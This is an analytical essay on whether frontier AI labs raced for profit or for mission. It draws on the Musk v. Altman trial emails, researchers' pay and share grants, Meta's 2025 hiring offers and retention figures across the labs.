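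Researchers who turned down more money would also be evidence against this view, as long as the comparison included what they expected their shares to be worth. Including shares matters most when they were granted shortly before a company lists on the stock market. Someone who gives up valuable shares to work at a university is a clearer case than someone who moves between two companies that are both about to list.

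Owners who paid for frontier models without expecting a return would be even harder for this view to explain. To count as an example, an owner would have to keep paying after accepting that the models would never earn the money back, directly or through another business. A failed investment wouldn't be enough, because the owner may have expected it to succeed. If only one or two owners were willing to keep paying, the selection argument would still explain why most of the other laboratories had dropped out.

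## Did the founders race before there was revenue?

In its first years, OpenAI tried to catch up with Google using money from donors, who could not profit from its success. This comes close to being evidence against the profit view. DeepMind, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence also started with nothing to sell, but their backers bought shares and could hope to make money later.

| Laboratory | Income at the start | Who paid | Financial return on offer |
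| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind, 2010 | No significant sales | Private investors, then Google from 2014 | Shares, which Google bought |
| OpenAI, 2015 | Donations | Musk and other donors | None |
| Anthropic, 2021 | None until it sold access to Claude | Private investors | Shares |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | None | Private investors | Shares |

### Laboratories with nothing to sell

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the stated aim of solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. The company had no significant sales when Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, but its investors made money because Google wanted the team and its technology.

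Google then paid DeepMind's costs. In a January 2018 email, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla, estimated that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection on LessWrong. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about $20 billion in 2016, so Karpathy considered DeepMind "fairly cheap" even if it had no revenue of its own. Alphabet could also use the research in its other products, so funding DeepMind doesn't show that it was indifferent to profit.

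Anthropic's founders had no product in 2021, but they had already seen OpenAI sell access to its language model GPT-3 and license it to Microsoft. Anthropic probably lost early sales by holding back Claude in 2022, which suggests that its founders weren't thinking only of revenue.

Safe Superintelligence had less prospect of early income because it planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence. But by June 2024, OpenAI's sales were in the billions of dollars a year, and investors in Safe Superintelligence could hope for a very large return if it succeeded.

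OpenAI's early years are a better test. Its tax returns show about $13 million in revenue for 2016 and $33 million for 2017, mostly from donations, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). The founders did think OpenAI might eventually earn money. Musk wrote in November 2015 that it should aim to bring in more than it spent "at some point", but he wanted any surplus to go into its reserves. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told him six months later that OpenAI might generate revenue "one day".

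These messages are public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in April 2026, and the court released emails, texts and diary entries that the founders never expected outsiders to read.

### A plan to beat Google

On 25 May 2015, Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a Manhattan Project for AI.

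A month later Altman sent a fuller plan. He wanted the laboratory to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as a "first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology. Five people would decide how to use it for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk and Bill Gates as three of the five. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

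This is the mission argument in almost the form Anthropic uses today. But Altman was seeking support from a rich man who already feared DeepMind, and he may have chosen the argument most likely to persuade him.

The founders' objection to Google was mainly about power. Musk suggested calling the new laboratory Freemind, to contrast with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever reminded Musk of his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and said they shared it. A safe AGI under Google's control would not have reassured them. This was what "Racing to the Precipice" calls enmity, which gives a team reason to accept a higher risk of disaster to stop its rival from winning.

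Hassabis thought the danger came from OpenAI, so each side had an argument for getting ahead of the other. The Verge reports that in January 2016 he told Musk that giving AI away would not solve the safety problem and was "actually very dangerous".

The fear affected what OpenAI did. In February 2016, Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of building "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He told his co-founders to "redouble our efforts" to hire and to give the company "a high sense of urgency". When Brockman asked him about pay two days later, Musk told him to offer more, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". OpenAI was racing, in the sense that it was spending more and hurrying because a rival might win.

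There is much less evidence that OpenAI became careless. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. In April, OpenAI promised in its charter to help a safer rival. But this restraint required little sacrifice at the time, because OpenAI's most impressive system played the video game Dota 2 and nobody was asking the company to give up a product.

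Some of those involved also considered slowing the rival down. In February 2018, Shivon Zilis, Musk's link to OpenAI, urged him to find a way to slow Hassabis. Otherwise, she saw "a very low probability of a good future". Musk doubted he could do much.

### Hiring against DeepMind

Three days before OpenAI's launch in December 2015, Musk complained to Altman about the opening of the announcement. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," he wrote. In his own draft, he admitted that the pay was low compared with what others would offer, and hoped that the goal and the nonprofit structure would matter more to the best researchers.

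Altman proposed building the first general AI six months before Musk's remark, when there was no staff to recruit for or retain. OpenAI wanted researchers so that it could beat Google, although Musk's remark, read alone, could suggest that the mission was a recruiting slogan.

The hiring contest did make the race more expensive, and it began the day OpenAI launched. That morning, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day. According to *OpenAI Email Archives*, the founding staff had accepted salaries of $175,000. In response to the rumour, OpenAI raised them by $100,000, or 57%, the day after the launch and asked the staff to promise to ignore other offers.

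Musk also wanted quick results to impress recruits. In February 2016 he said OpenAI had to achieve something within six to nine months that was significant enough for "key talent around the world to sit up and take notice". Sutskever answered that they could manage a "conventionally significant" result in that time, but one that changed the field would be harder and take longer. The need to attract staff therefore gave OpenAI a reason to prefer the quicker project, at least at first.

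OpenAI was asking some candidates to take large pay cuts. New recruits were getting a $175,000 salary and a target bonus of $125,000, or $300,000 in all. Andrew Tulloch, whom Brockman was trying to hire, was getting $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock, so he would have lost $500,000 a year on those terms. Brockman reported that Tulloch was close to accepting but worried about "such a large paycut". Another candidate, Ian Goodfellow, was getting $765,000 a year in cash and stock at Google.

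Researchers who accepted this kind of pay cut didn't do so for a stake in OpenAI's profits, because the nonprofit had no shares. They could take part of their pay as stock in Y Combinator or in Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Altman wanted their financial gains to be "uncorrelated to what they build". This makes OpenAI's early recruits much better evidence of non-financial motives than people who move between companies about to list on the stock market. They might still have expected working at OpenAI to help their careers, and anyone who chose stock may have expected it to rise.

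Mission and interesting work could not always make up for lower pay. Goodfellow joined OpenAI but had returned to Google by January 2018, when Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only on comp". A year later, OpenAI said it was creating a capped-profit company partly to attract employees with "startup-like equity".

### The chief executive's title

In the summer of 2017, the founders began negotiating over a for-profit version of OpenAI. Musk and Altman each wanted to be its chief executive, which worried Brockman and Sutskever. On 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever sent them both a long email titled "Honest Thoughts".

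They wrote that Musk had told them he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he had also said he hated the job. They concluded that "absolute control is extremely important to you", and that he might refuse to give it up once OpenAI was close to AGI. They argued that it made no sense to try to prevent a dictatorship under Hassabis by creating a company in which Musk could become a dictator.

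They were just as puzzled by Altman. "We don't understand why the CEO title is so important to you," they wrote, adding that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Altman replied to the group the next morning, saying only that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

Musk's wish for control could have come from the mission, since someone afraid of what others would do with AGI has good reason to want the deciding vote. But a week before the email, Musk had proposed appointing four of the first seven directors, which would have given him initial control whatever his title. The title would have added public recognition. It could also have been useful, because a famous chief executive can raise money and attract staff more easily than a famous director.

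Prestige mattered to Musk in at least one practical way. In November 2015, Brockman was planning to announce $100 million in funding, and Musk told him to use a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. OpenAI announced $1 billion in commitments, and Musk promised to cover whatever others didn't provide.

He was less willing to pay for a race he expected to lose. In December 2018 he compared OpenAI with Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he wrote was hopelessly behind SpaceX. He added that only Bezos's ego kept him from seeing it. Altman answered, "None of us want to be Bezos here!"

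Brockman and Sutskever had worked closely with both men for nearly two years and could not tell what was driving them. The emails are good evidence that the founders cared about status and control, among other things, but they can't show how much either contributed to the hurry.

### Shares and the diary

Musk raised the question of profit well before OpenAI had a product. In December 2016, he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that OpenAI was not on a path to catch up. Making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been the wrong decision, he wrote, because the "Sense of urgency is not as high." Musk was a demanding employer and was judging from a distance, but if he was right, the hope of profit would have made OpenAI race harder than it did from fear of DeepMind alone.

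Musk also wanted the extra urgency in order to beat DeepMind, so profit was a way to win a race he had entered for another reason. A person may want a company's staff to be motivated by money without being motivated by it himself.

In September 2017 the founders discussed who would own the new company. Brockman and Sutskever proposed giving Musk 51.20% of the shares and Altman and themselves 11.01% each. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) claims that Musk said he deserved a majority and wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. A 51.20% stake would be worth that much if the company were worth about $156 billion, although Musk may not have meant all of the money to come from OpenAI.

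Brockman also thought about becoming rich. "Financially, what would take me to $1B?" he wrote in his diary, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk*. With 11.01% of the shares, he would have needed OpenAI to be worth about $9.1 billion for his stake to reach that amount.

He and Sutskever made a similar admission to their colleagues. In "Honest Thoughts" they said they had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They had not objected earlier to Musk's control because they thought their shares were good enough. This is unusually strong evidence for the profit view because the admission made them look worse.

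Brockman and Sutskever then put the deal at risk by objecting. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough, and he withdrew the offer that afternoon. Brockman may have expected to do better financially without Musk, since he wrote in his diary that accepting Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". The objection therefore doesn't clearly show that the two men put the mission ahead of large shareholdings.

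By November, Musk was proposing to merge OpenAI into Tesla. Brockman ranked a for-profit company with a suitable control structure first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and leaving to start something else third. He wrote that "we prefer the non-profit to tesla". Tesla could have offered him valuable shares and far more computing power, so he evidently cared about independence as well as money.

In August 2018 Altman told Musk by email that he was not planning to take any shares and was "not doing this for the money anyway". He added that he might want a stake if OpenAI failed to build AGI but built something else valuable. Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money, was unimpressed by the investment terms that came with the email and called them "Pretty plain vanilla".

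Musk is hard to fit into any single explanation. He donated about $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and a donation cannot earn a return. But he then sought a majority of the shares, and in August 2017, during the argument over control, he stopped his usual quarterly donation of $5 million. In 2019 he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the capped-profit company.

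### What the trial did not settle

Lawyers chose these exhibits to win a case. Brockman's diary runs to hundreds of pages, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*, but the public has seen only the passages that one side or the other found useful.

The quotations read quite differently in context. Musk's lawyers quoted him as saying in September 2017 that OpenAI should remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". In the full notes, which OpenAI published, he was asking how to turn it into one that was also "B-corp or C-corp or something", meaning a company with shareholders. His lawyers also quoted Brockman's conclusion that "we truly want the b-corp", but left out Sutskever's remark, earlier in the same entry, that he could be happy in a nonprofit.

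OpenAI chose what to publish for its own reasons. It printed long extracts about the negotiations in its reply, but Tom's Hardware noted that it didn't address the passage about $1 billion there. OpenAI's account of Musk's plans for Mars also comes from people he was suing.

A nine-person advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, so it never had to decide whether the founders had put profit ahead of the mission. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding on 18 May 2026. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* lists the claims at trial as breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

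The exhibits also cover only one of the four laboratories. They contain little about DeepMind's founders beyond what their rivals thought of them, and nobody has released similar documents from the founding of Anthropic or Safe Superintelligence.

For OpenAI, the evidence of racing before revenue is strongest up to the middle of 2017. The founders set out to build AGI before Google, raised salaries because of DeepMind and pressed for quick results, all on donated money and before they were discussing shares in the venture. This pattern is unlikely to be a product of selective quotation, since it appears in messages that both sides released. Once negotiations over shares began, the founders were deciding both how to beat Google and how much of the company each would own, so the two motives can no longer be separated.

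### What donations could pay for

A laboratory could race on donations in 2015 because racing was cheap. In a June 2017 email, Sutskever explained why this was changing. A large cluster of chips had once let a laboratory run more experiments, but not run a single large experiment faster, so a university could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips on one experiment, so an experiment could be up to 100 times bigger. To compete, a laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before.

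A month later, Sutskever asked to increase OpenAI's cluster from 600 chips to 5,000. He estimated it would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. Together that was about half of OpenAI's 2017 revenue. He also thought AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware.

OpenAI's donors gave far less than $10 billion. OpenAI (2025) told the court that it had received about $133.2 million in donations between 2016 and 2020, roughly 13% of the $1 billion it had announced. Less than $45 million came from Musk and more than $90 million from others, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). At the average rate for 2016 to 2020, donors would have needed about 375 years to give that much.

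After the negotiations collapsed, the founders disagreed about how much more they could raise in donations. Brockman and Sutskever thought a serious effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. By January 2018, Brockman was reporting some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments" among the people he had approached. Many of them believed that AGI might be near, but they would invest much more for a share of it than they would donate for the good of humanity.

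Musk's fear had a limit too. Brockman's diary records a conversation with Zilis in which they assumed that Musk would not put billions of his own money into a nonprofit, because he would not give up on Mars. Brockman wondered why not, if Musk really thought that AGI would come first and "change everything". Musk told Brockman that donors who saw $10 billion would "run to the hills".

On 26 December 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant beside Google unless it changed dramatically. He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." Brockman later testified that Musk's engagement "depended directly on how likely he thought it was we'd succeed", according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge.

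Musk still wanted to compete and to keep AGI out of Google's hands, but he now wanted to pay for it with money from Tesla's car sales. He had told a friend the month before that he was trying to counter Google through Tesla, which had cash flow of billions of dollars a year.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, about seven and a half times as much as donors gave it in five years. Even then, OpenAI planned to focus "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to make money only after it had built safe AGI.

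The early donations to OpenAI show that fear of a rival could sustain a laboratory costing tens of millions of dollars a year, but not that it could sustain one on the scale of 2026. Tom's Hardware's estimate of Anthropic's computing costs implies that the company spent as much on training, research and internal use every four days in the first half of 2026 as OpenAI's donors gave in five years.

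## What researchers moved for in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's first recruits had to accept large pay cuts, so their motives were fairly easy to infer. By 2025 the frontier laboratories were among the best-paying employers in the world. A researcher who joined one might want the money, the chips, the colleagues or a part in building AGI, and the same job often offered all four. The most informative cases are those in which someone turned down higher pay or left a leading laboratory for one that was behind.

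### Meta's offers in the summer of 2025

Meta began its hiring spree after Llama 4 failed to meet expectations. In June 2025 it invested about $14 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI models. The deal gave Meta 49% of Scale and brought Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, to Meta to lead a new superintelligence team (Nusca and Sternlicht, *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for ‘superintelligence’ effort*, 2025). The Decoder (2025) reported that Meta invested partly to attract skilled staff.

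Altman said on a podcast that month that Meta was offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million and even more in annual pay. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, called this "dishonest" and "exaggerated" in a leaked internal meeting. He said only a few senior people had received very high offers, and that these were complex packages, not simple cash bonuses.

WIRED then reported offers of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year. At least ten had gone to people at OpenAI, and they included shares that vested immediately, so recruits could keep them from the first day. Altman and Bosworth may therefore have been describing the same offers, because $100 million in the first year, much of it in such shares, is very close to a signing bonus.

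Meta's first three recruits from OpenAI were Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had opened OpenAI's Zurich office months earlier. Beyer denied getting a $100 million bonus. Four more followed within days, including Shengjia Zhao, who became chief scientist of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. When Zuckerberg announced the lab at the end of June, his memo listed 11 new researchers besides Wang and Nat Friedman, the former head of the programming site GitHub, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

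On 28 June, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". He said the company was reviewing its pay. A few days later, Altman told researchers that "missionaries will beat mercenaries" and that Meta had failed to get its top choices and "had to go quite far down their list".

OpenAI's missionaries were also shareholders, and Altman had said on the podcast that if OpenAI succeeded, "everybody will do great financially". Chen evidently thought OpenAI would have to pay people more to keep them, even if they believed in the mission.

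### Who refused

The Decoder reported that some OpenAI staff doubted they would have as much influence at Meta, and that one said of the $300 million, "that's about how much it would take for me to go work at Meta". Axios cited a Wall Street Journal report that Meta's poor record in generative AI had made some recruits hesitate. Both reports fit the theory of compensating differentials, which holds that employers must pay more to fill less attractive jobs.

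Several researchers who first turned Meta down later joined it. Andrew Tulloch, whom Brockman had tried to recruit in 2016, had co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. The Wall Street Journal reported that he turned down a Meta package that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years, though Meta called that description inaccurate. Tulloch joined Meta in October 2025. Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher at another startup, rejected about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million, according to The New York Times.

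Amodei refused to match Meta's offers to Anthropic employees. According to OODA Loop, he said that matching them would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached, and that people were staying anyway. Matching would also have been expensive, because a company that gives ten people huge raises may have to give hundreds of their colleagues smaller ones.

Staying at Anthropic also turned out to be a good investment. The company was worth $183 billion in September 2025 and about $1.5 trillion at its listing price in November 2026, roughly eight times as much. Ignoring dilution, if someone turned down $80 million from Meta while holding $10 million in Anthropic shares, those shares would have grown to about the amount Meta offered. Nobody could have known this in 2025, but a researcher who believed that AGI was near could have expected something like it. Belief in the mission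 is hard to separate from belief in the shares because both depend on the technology succeeding.

### Reported offers and confirmed pay

The largest pay figures reported in 2025 come from unnamed sources or from executives with an interest in the dispute. Even if ten people had accepted $300 million each over four years, Meta would have paid them a total of $750 million a year, or about 1% of its annual spending on servers, data centres and networks.

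Anthropic's listing documents give firmer figures, but only for the whole workforce. The company recorded $1.2 billion in share-based pay for 2025 and $2.2 billion for the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Spread across the roughly 5,300 staff Anthropic had by September, the half-year figure is about $415,000 per person. The true average was probably higher, because the workforce was growing and there were fewer staff in the first half.

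These accounts greatly understate what the staff gained. Companies generally record an option, a right to buy a share at a fixed price, at its estimated value on the day they grant it, and don't add to that cost when the share price rises. Anthropic had also recorded nothing for its restricted stock units, which are promises of free shares, because they depended on the company listing on a stock exchange.

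By the end of June, Anthropic staff's options were worth $98.2 billion more than they would cost to exercise, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Cameron (2026) calculated in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* that options and other share awards were together worth over $270 billion at the closing price on the first day of trading.

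The money is spread very unevenly. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* cites estimates from the share-tracking site Hill.com that about 600 employees hold more than $100 million each and that 96% hold more than $1 million. The figures come from a model because the filing doesn't list what each employee owns.

### What Meta bought

Meta's pay offers succeeded in attracting researchers, at least at first. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) lists 41 publicly reported moves between seven frontier laboratories from January 2025 to August 2026. Of these, 24 were to Meta, mostly in June and July 2025. But in 2026, 11 of the 14 moves were to OpenAI or Anthropic.

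Software compiled the list from press reports in under ten minutes, so it overrepresents famous people and omits some moves. For example, it shows nobody joining OpenAI in 2025, although WIRED reported in August of that year that Avi Verma and Ethan Knight had returned to the company after less than a month at Meta's new laboratory. Money may have attracted them to Meta, but it wasn't enough to keep them there. LeCun also left Meta.

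A year after Meta's hiring spree, the prevailing view was that Anthropic led the field, with OpenAI close behind, according to Semafor. The hiring had not made Meta the leader, but it may still have been worth the money, because Meta might have fallen further behind without those researchers.

### Thinking Machines and the first-year shares

Thirteen of the 42 people on Thinking Machines' founding team, including three of the company's six co-founders, left in just over a year, according to Realtid's *Hoppade av OpenAI för att starta rival*, a Swedish article based on Business Insider's reporting. Seven people left the company for Meta. In the summer of 2025, Murati had told WIRED that nobody at the company had accepted Meta's offers.

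Several of the departures came just after the staff's first shares vested. Startups often grant shares that vest over four years, with none vesting until the employee has stayed for 12 months. A researcher with a $40 million grant would receive nothing by leaving after 11 months but $10 million by staying one more, so a researcher who becomes unhappy in the eighth month has a strong reason to wait.

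A cluster of exits around that date shows that people care enough about their shares to time their departures around it, but it doesn't explain why they wanted to leave. They might have disliked the company's direction, missed having more chips or received a better offer.

Thinking Machines also kept hiring and grew to more than 150 people in the same period. One recruit, a creator of the widely used programming tool PyTorch, left Meta, the industry's most aggressive bidder, to join the startup even though it was well behind the frontier. Its shares might have made him richer in the end, but his choice is hard to explain by a laboratory's lead or the size of its computing clusters.

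Two of the co-founders who left, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went to OpenAI in January 2026. According to Keenable, Zoph moved to Google DeepMind and Metz to Meta in August. OpenAI was ahead of Meta and preparing to go public, so Metz left a stronger laboratory and a likely windfall. Meta may have compensated him for the shares he gave up, but his terms haven't been disclosed.

### Google's losses in 2026

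On 19 May 2026, Karpathy joined Anthropic's team for pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. On 18 June, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI. He co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, and helped lead Gemini. The next day, John Jumper announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. He shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

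Shazeer's career shows that money can't guarantee a researcher will stay. He left Google in 2021 because it wouldn't release a chatbot he had helped build, according to the Chinese outlet 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026). Google later paid about $2.7 billion in a deal to bring him back from his startup, Character.AI, but he stayed for less than two years. OpenAI's shares could have attracted him, since the company had already filed confidentially for a stock market listing when he joined. But he was very rich by then, and he had left Google before over what it would release.

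Jumper gave little public explanation for his move. According to Lacsina's *The AI talent war just escalated*, he called DeepMind a "special place" and said he would take a short break before starting at Anthropic. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said startups can often offer researchers less bureaucracy and a stronger focus on advanced AI. Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues followed him to Anthropic soon afterwards, which suggests that colleagues also influence where researchers choose to work.

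Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 7% on the following Monday. Other news may have contributed, but even a much smaller reaction gives a company a financial reason to keep famous researchers. A 1% fall in the shares of a $3 trillion company costs its shareholders $30 billion, about 11 times what Google paid in the Shazeer deal. Semafor's reporter thought the market had overreacted, because recent graduates were more likely to make the next breakthroughs than someone famous for older discoveries.

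Hassabis replied that Google had "by far the biggest and broadest research bench" of any laboratory and won its fair share of the best people. In August, however, DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had worked at Google for 27 years, left with three other senior researchers to found a startup called Discovery Loop. The same afternoon, Hassabis announced that he would hand over daily control of DeepMind and become its chairman.

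Zeki Data, a British company, used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reported the results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. Of those who had left in the previous year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

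These figures support part of Hassabis's reply, since DeepMind was still growing. Its number of specialists in language and multimodal models was probably rising too, though their share of the staff was probably falling. Zeki reported a net loss in these fields because their specialists made up 19.2% of leavers and only 15.6% of joiners. That comparison is misleading because it ignores that DeepMind hired more people than it lost. If it hired two people for each one it lost, every 100 departures would have removed about 19 specialists while 200 arrivals brought in about 31.

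Current and former DeepMind staff gave Nolan several reasons for the departures:

- cash offers from Meta and Microsoft
- shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, which hadn't yet listed
- frustration about Google's place in the race
- low morale
- the shift from open-ended research to improving and selling Gemini.

Frustration about Google's position supports the view that a laboratory needs to be ahead of its rivals to keep its staff. But only five people gave these reasons, and we can't tell from their accounts how much each reason mattered.

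DeepMind also made it harder to publish in 2025, introducing stricter reviews and a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said that hiring and retention deteriorated at about the same time. The publishing rules may have led some people to leave, but they don't explain why Anthropic was the most common destination, since it also keeps its most advanced models closed.

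Total computing power doesn't explain these moves either. Google's own chips are one of its main attractions for researchers, while Anthropic has said it is short of capacity. A researcher at Anthropic might still get more chips than one at Google, where many more people and products compete for them. But Dean's new startup can hardly have offered more chips than Google did.

### Retention across the laboratories

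The venture capital firm SignalFire published the best-known retention figures in 2025. They measure how many of the people the laboratories hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. SignalFire's 2026 edition has no retention figures for individual laboratories, so Zeki's data are more recent.

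| Laboratory | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

Anthropic comes first on both measures, but fast growth inflates its ratio of hires to departures. Zeki puts annual growth in research and engineering staff at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. If those rates applied in 2025, Anthropic would have lost about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI about 21. That would make Anthropic's loss rate about a third of OpenAI's, rather than the roughly one quarter suggested by the raw ratios. New staff also rarely leave before their first shares vest, which favors the fastest-growing company.

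SignalFire's retention figures don't have this problem, because they follow people for two years after they join. Anthropic's and DeepMind's retention rates differ by only two percentage points, and some of DeepMind's retention may have come from contracts that stopped people who left from joining a competitor. The figure for Meta may cover the whole company. LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI staff separately, so SignalFire (2026) left Meta out of its comparison of AI laboratories.

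Fortune (2025) also reported that a move by an engineer from OpenAI to Anthropic was eight times as likely as one in the opposite direction. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to one in Anthropic's favour. If these ratios compare the number of people moving in each direction, they depend partly on the size of each laboratory. For example, if two laboratories had 1,000 and 250 engineers and each lost 2% of them to the other, 20 people would move one way and five the other, a ratio of four to one, even though engineers at both were equally likely to move. SignalFire (2025) acknowledged that some of the flow was to be expected because Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team.

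SignalFire's retention data are still useful for separating mission from money because they end before Meta's offers and before most of the rise in Anthropic's value. Weinberg writes in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that employees who joined in 2024 had little reason to expect such wealth, since Anthropic's sales the year before were only about $41 million. But the company's valuation rose from about $4 billion in the spring of 2023 to $61.5 billion by March 2025, so employees already had a financial reason to stay.

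Amodei told investors that Anthropic looked for people "oriented toward the public benefit" and turned down talented applicants who didn't fit. Its high retention may therefore come from hiring people who already believe in its goals. That would still be evidence that mission matters, but another laboratory couldn't expect the same retention just by adopting Anthropic's mission statement.

### How shares hold people in place

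By 2026, shares had become such a strong reason to stay at Anthropic that retention was weak evidence of any other reason for staying. Weinberg calculated that someone who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would, on average, have about $66 million of stock once it all vested. If the options vest evenly over four years and two have passed, leaving would mean giving up $33 million, or $16.5 million for each remaining year. At the stock's original value, it would have meant giving up $250,000 a year.

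Andrew Benson, who founded Hill.com, said that knowing how much money they would lose had discouraged people from leaving, according to Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*, a Romanian report based on one from CNN. He also said that joining early mattered more than seniority, so a junior employee who joined in 2023 or 2024 would probably do better than a senior one who joined at the start of 2026. Karpathy and Jumper joined later still, so the rise in the value of the shares explains their moves less well, although people that famous may have negotiated large share grants.

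Anthropic's listing in November made it easier for staff to leave. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day, and many can sell another 35% after the company publishes its annual results. Palazzolo raised the question of departures that day in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, and the number who leave in 2027 should help answer it. An employee who stays after selling enough to retire comfortably has shown more commitment than one who was waiting for the first chance to sell.

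Donations are another test of what motivates staff. Anthropic matches charitable pledges, giving three shares for each one pledged by staff who joined before 17 May 2024, up to half of their vested shares. Later recruits get a one-for-one match on up to a quarter. An early employee who pledges $10 million therefore sends $40 million to charity. Pledging also seems to bring a little voting power. Zvi reports that Anthropic allots its special employee voting shares almost entirely in proportion to the shares staff have pledged.

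An employee who isn't motivated only by personal wealth may still have a financial reason to stay. Someone who gives away half of a fortune, for example, can give more if the shares rise. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, distinguishes true believers from "IPO hopefuls" and from effective altruists, who try to use their money and careers to do the most good. The prospect of a larger donation could have kept an effective altruist at Anthropic until the listing as effectively as the prospect of personal wealth kept others.

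### Moves that separate the motives

| Move | What it suggests | Another explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI researchers join Meta, June 2025 | Enough pay can outweigh a laboratory's lead | Meta also promised more chips per person |
| Verma and Knight return to OpenAI, August 2025 | Pay isn't enough to keep everyone | OpenAI may have improved its terms |
| Tulloch refuses Meta, then joins it | Refusing a high offer need not be final | His startup's prospects may have changed |
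| Founding staff leave Thinking Machines as shares vest | Shares affect when people leave | They may have wanted to leave for other reasons |
| A PyTorch creator leaves Meta for Thinking Machines | Some people will leave a richer company for a startup | The startup's shares could have risen |
| Metz leaves OpenAI for Meta, August 2026 | A lead and a coming listing aren't enough to keep everyone | Meta may have replaced his lost shares |
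| Dean and colleagues leave Google for their own startup | Independence can outweigh computing power | Founders own large stakes |

Money can explain every move in the table if it includes what researchers hoped their shares would be worth. It is therefore the best-supported motive, but also the hardest to rule out. Only a few cases clearly show researchers acting against their financial interest, and the best examples are still the researchers who joined OpenAI in 2016, who received no shares in it.

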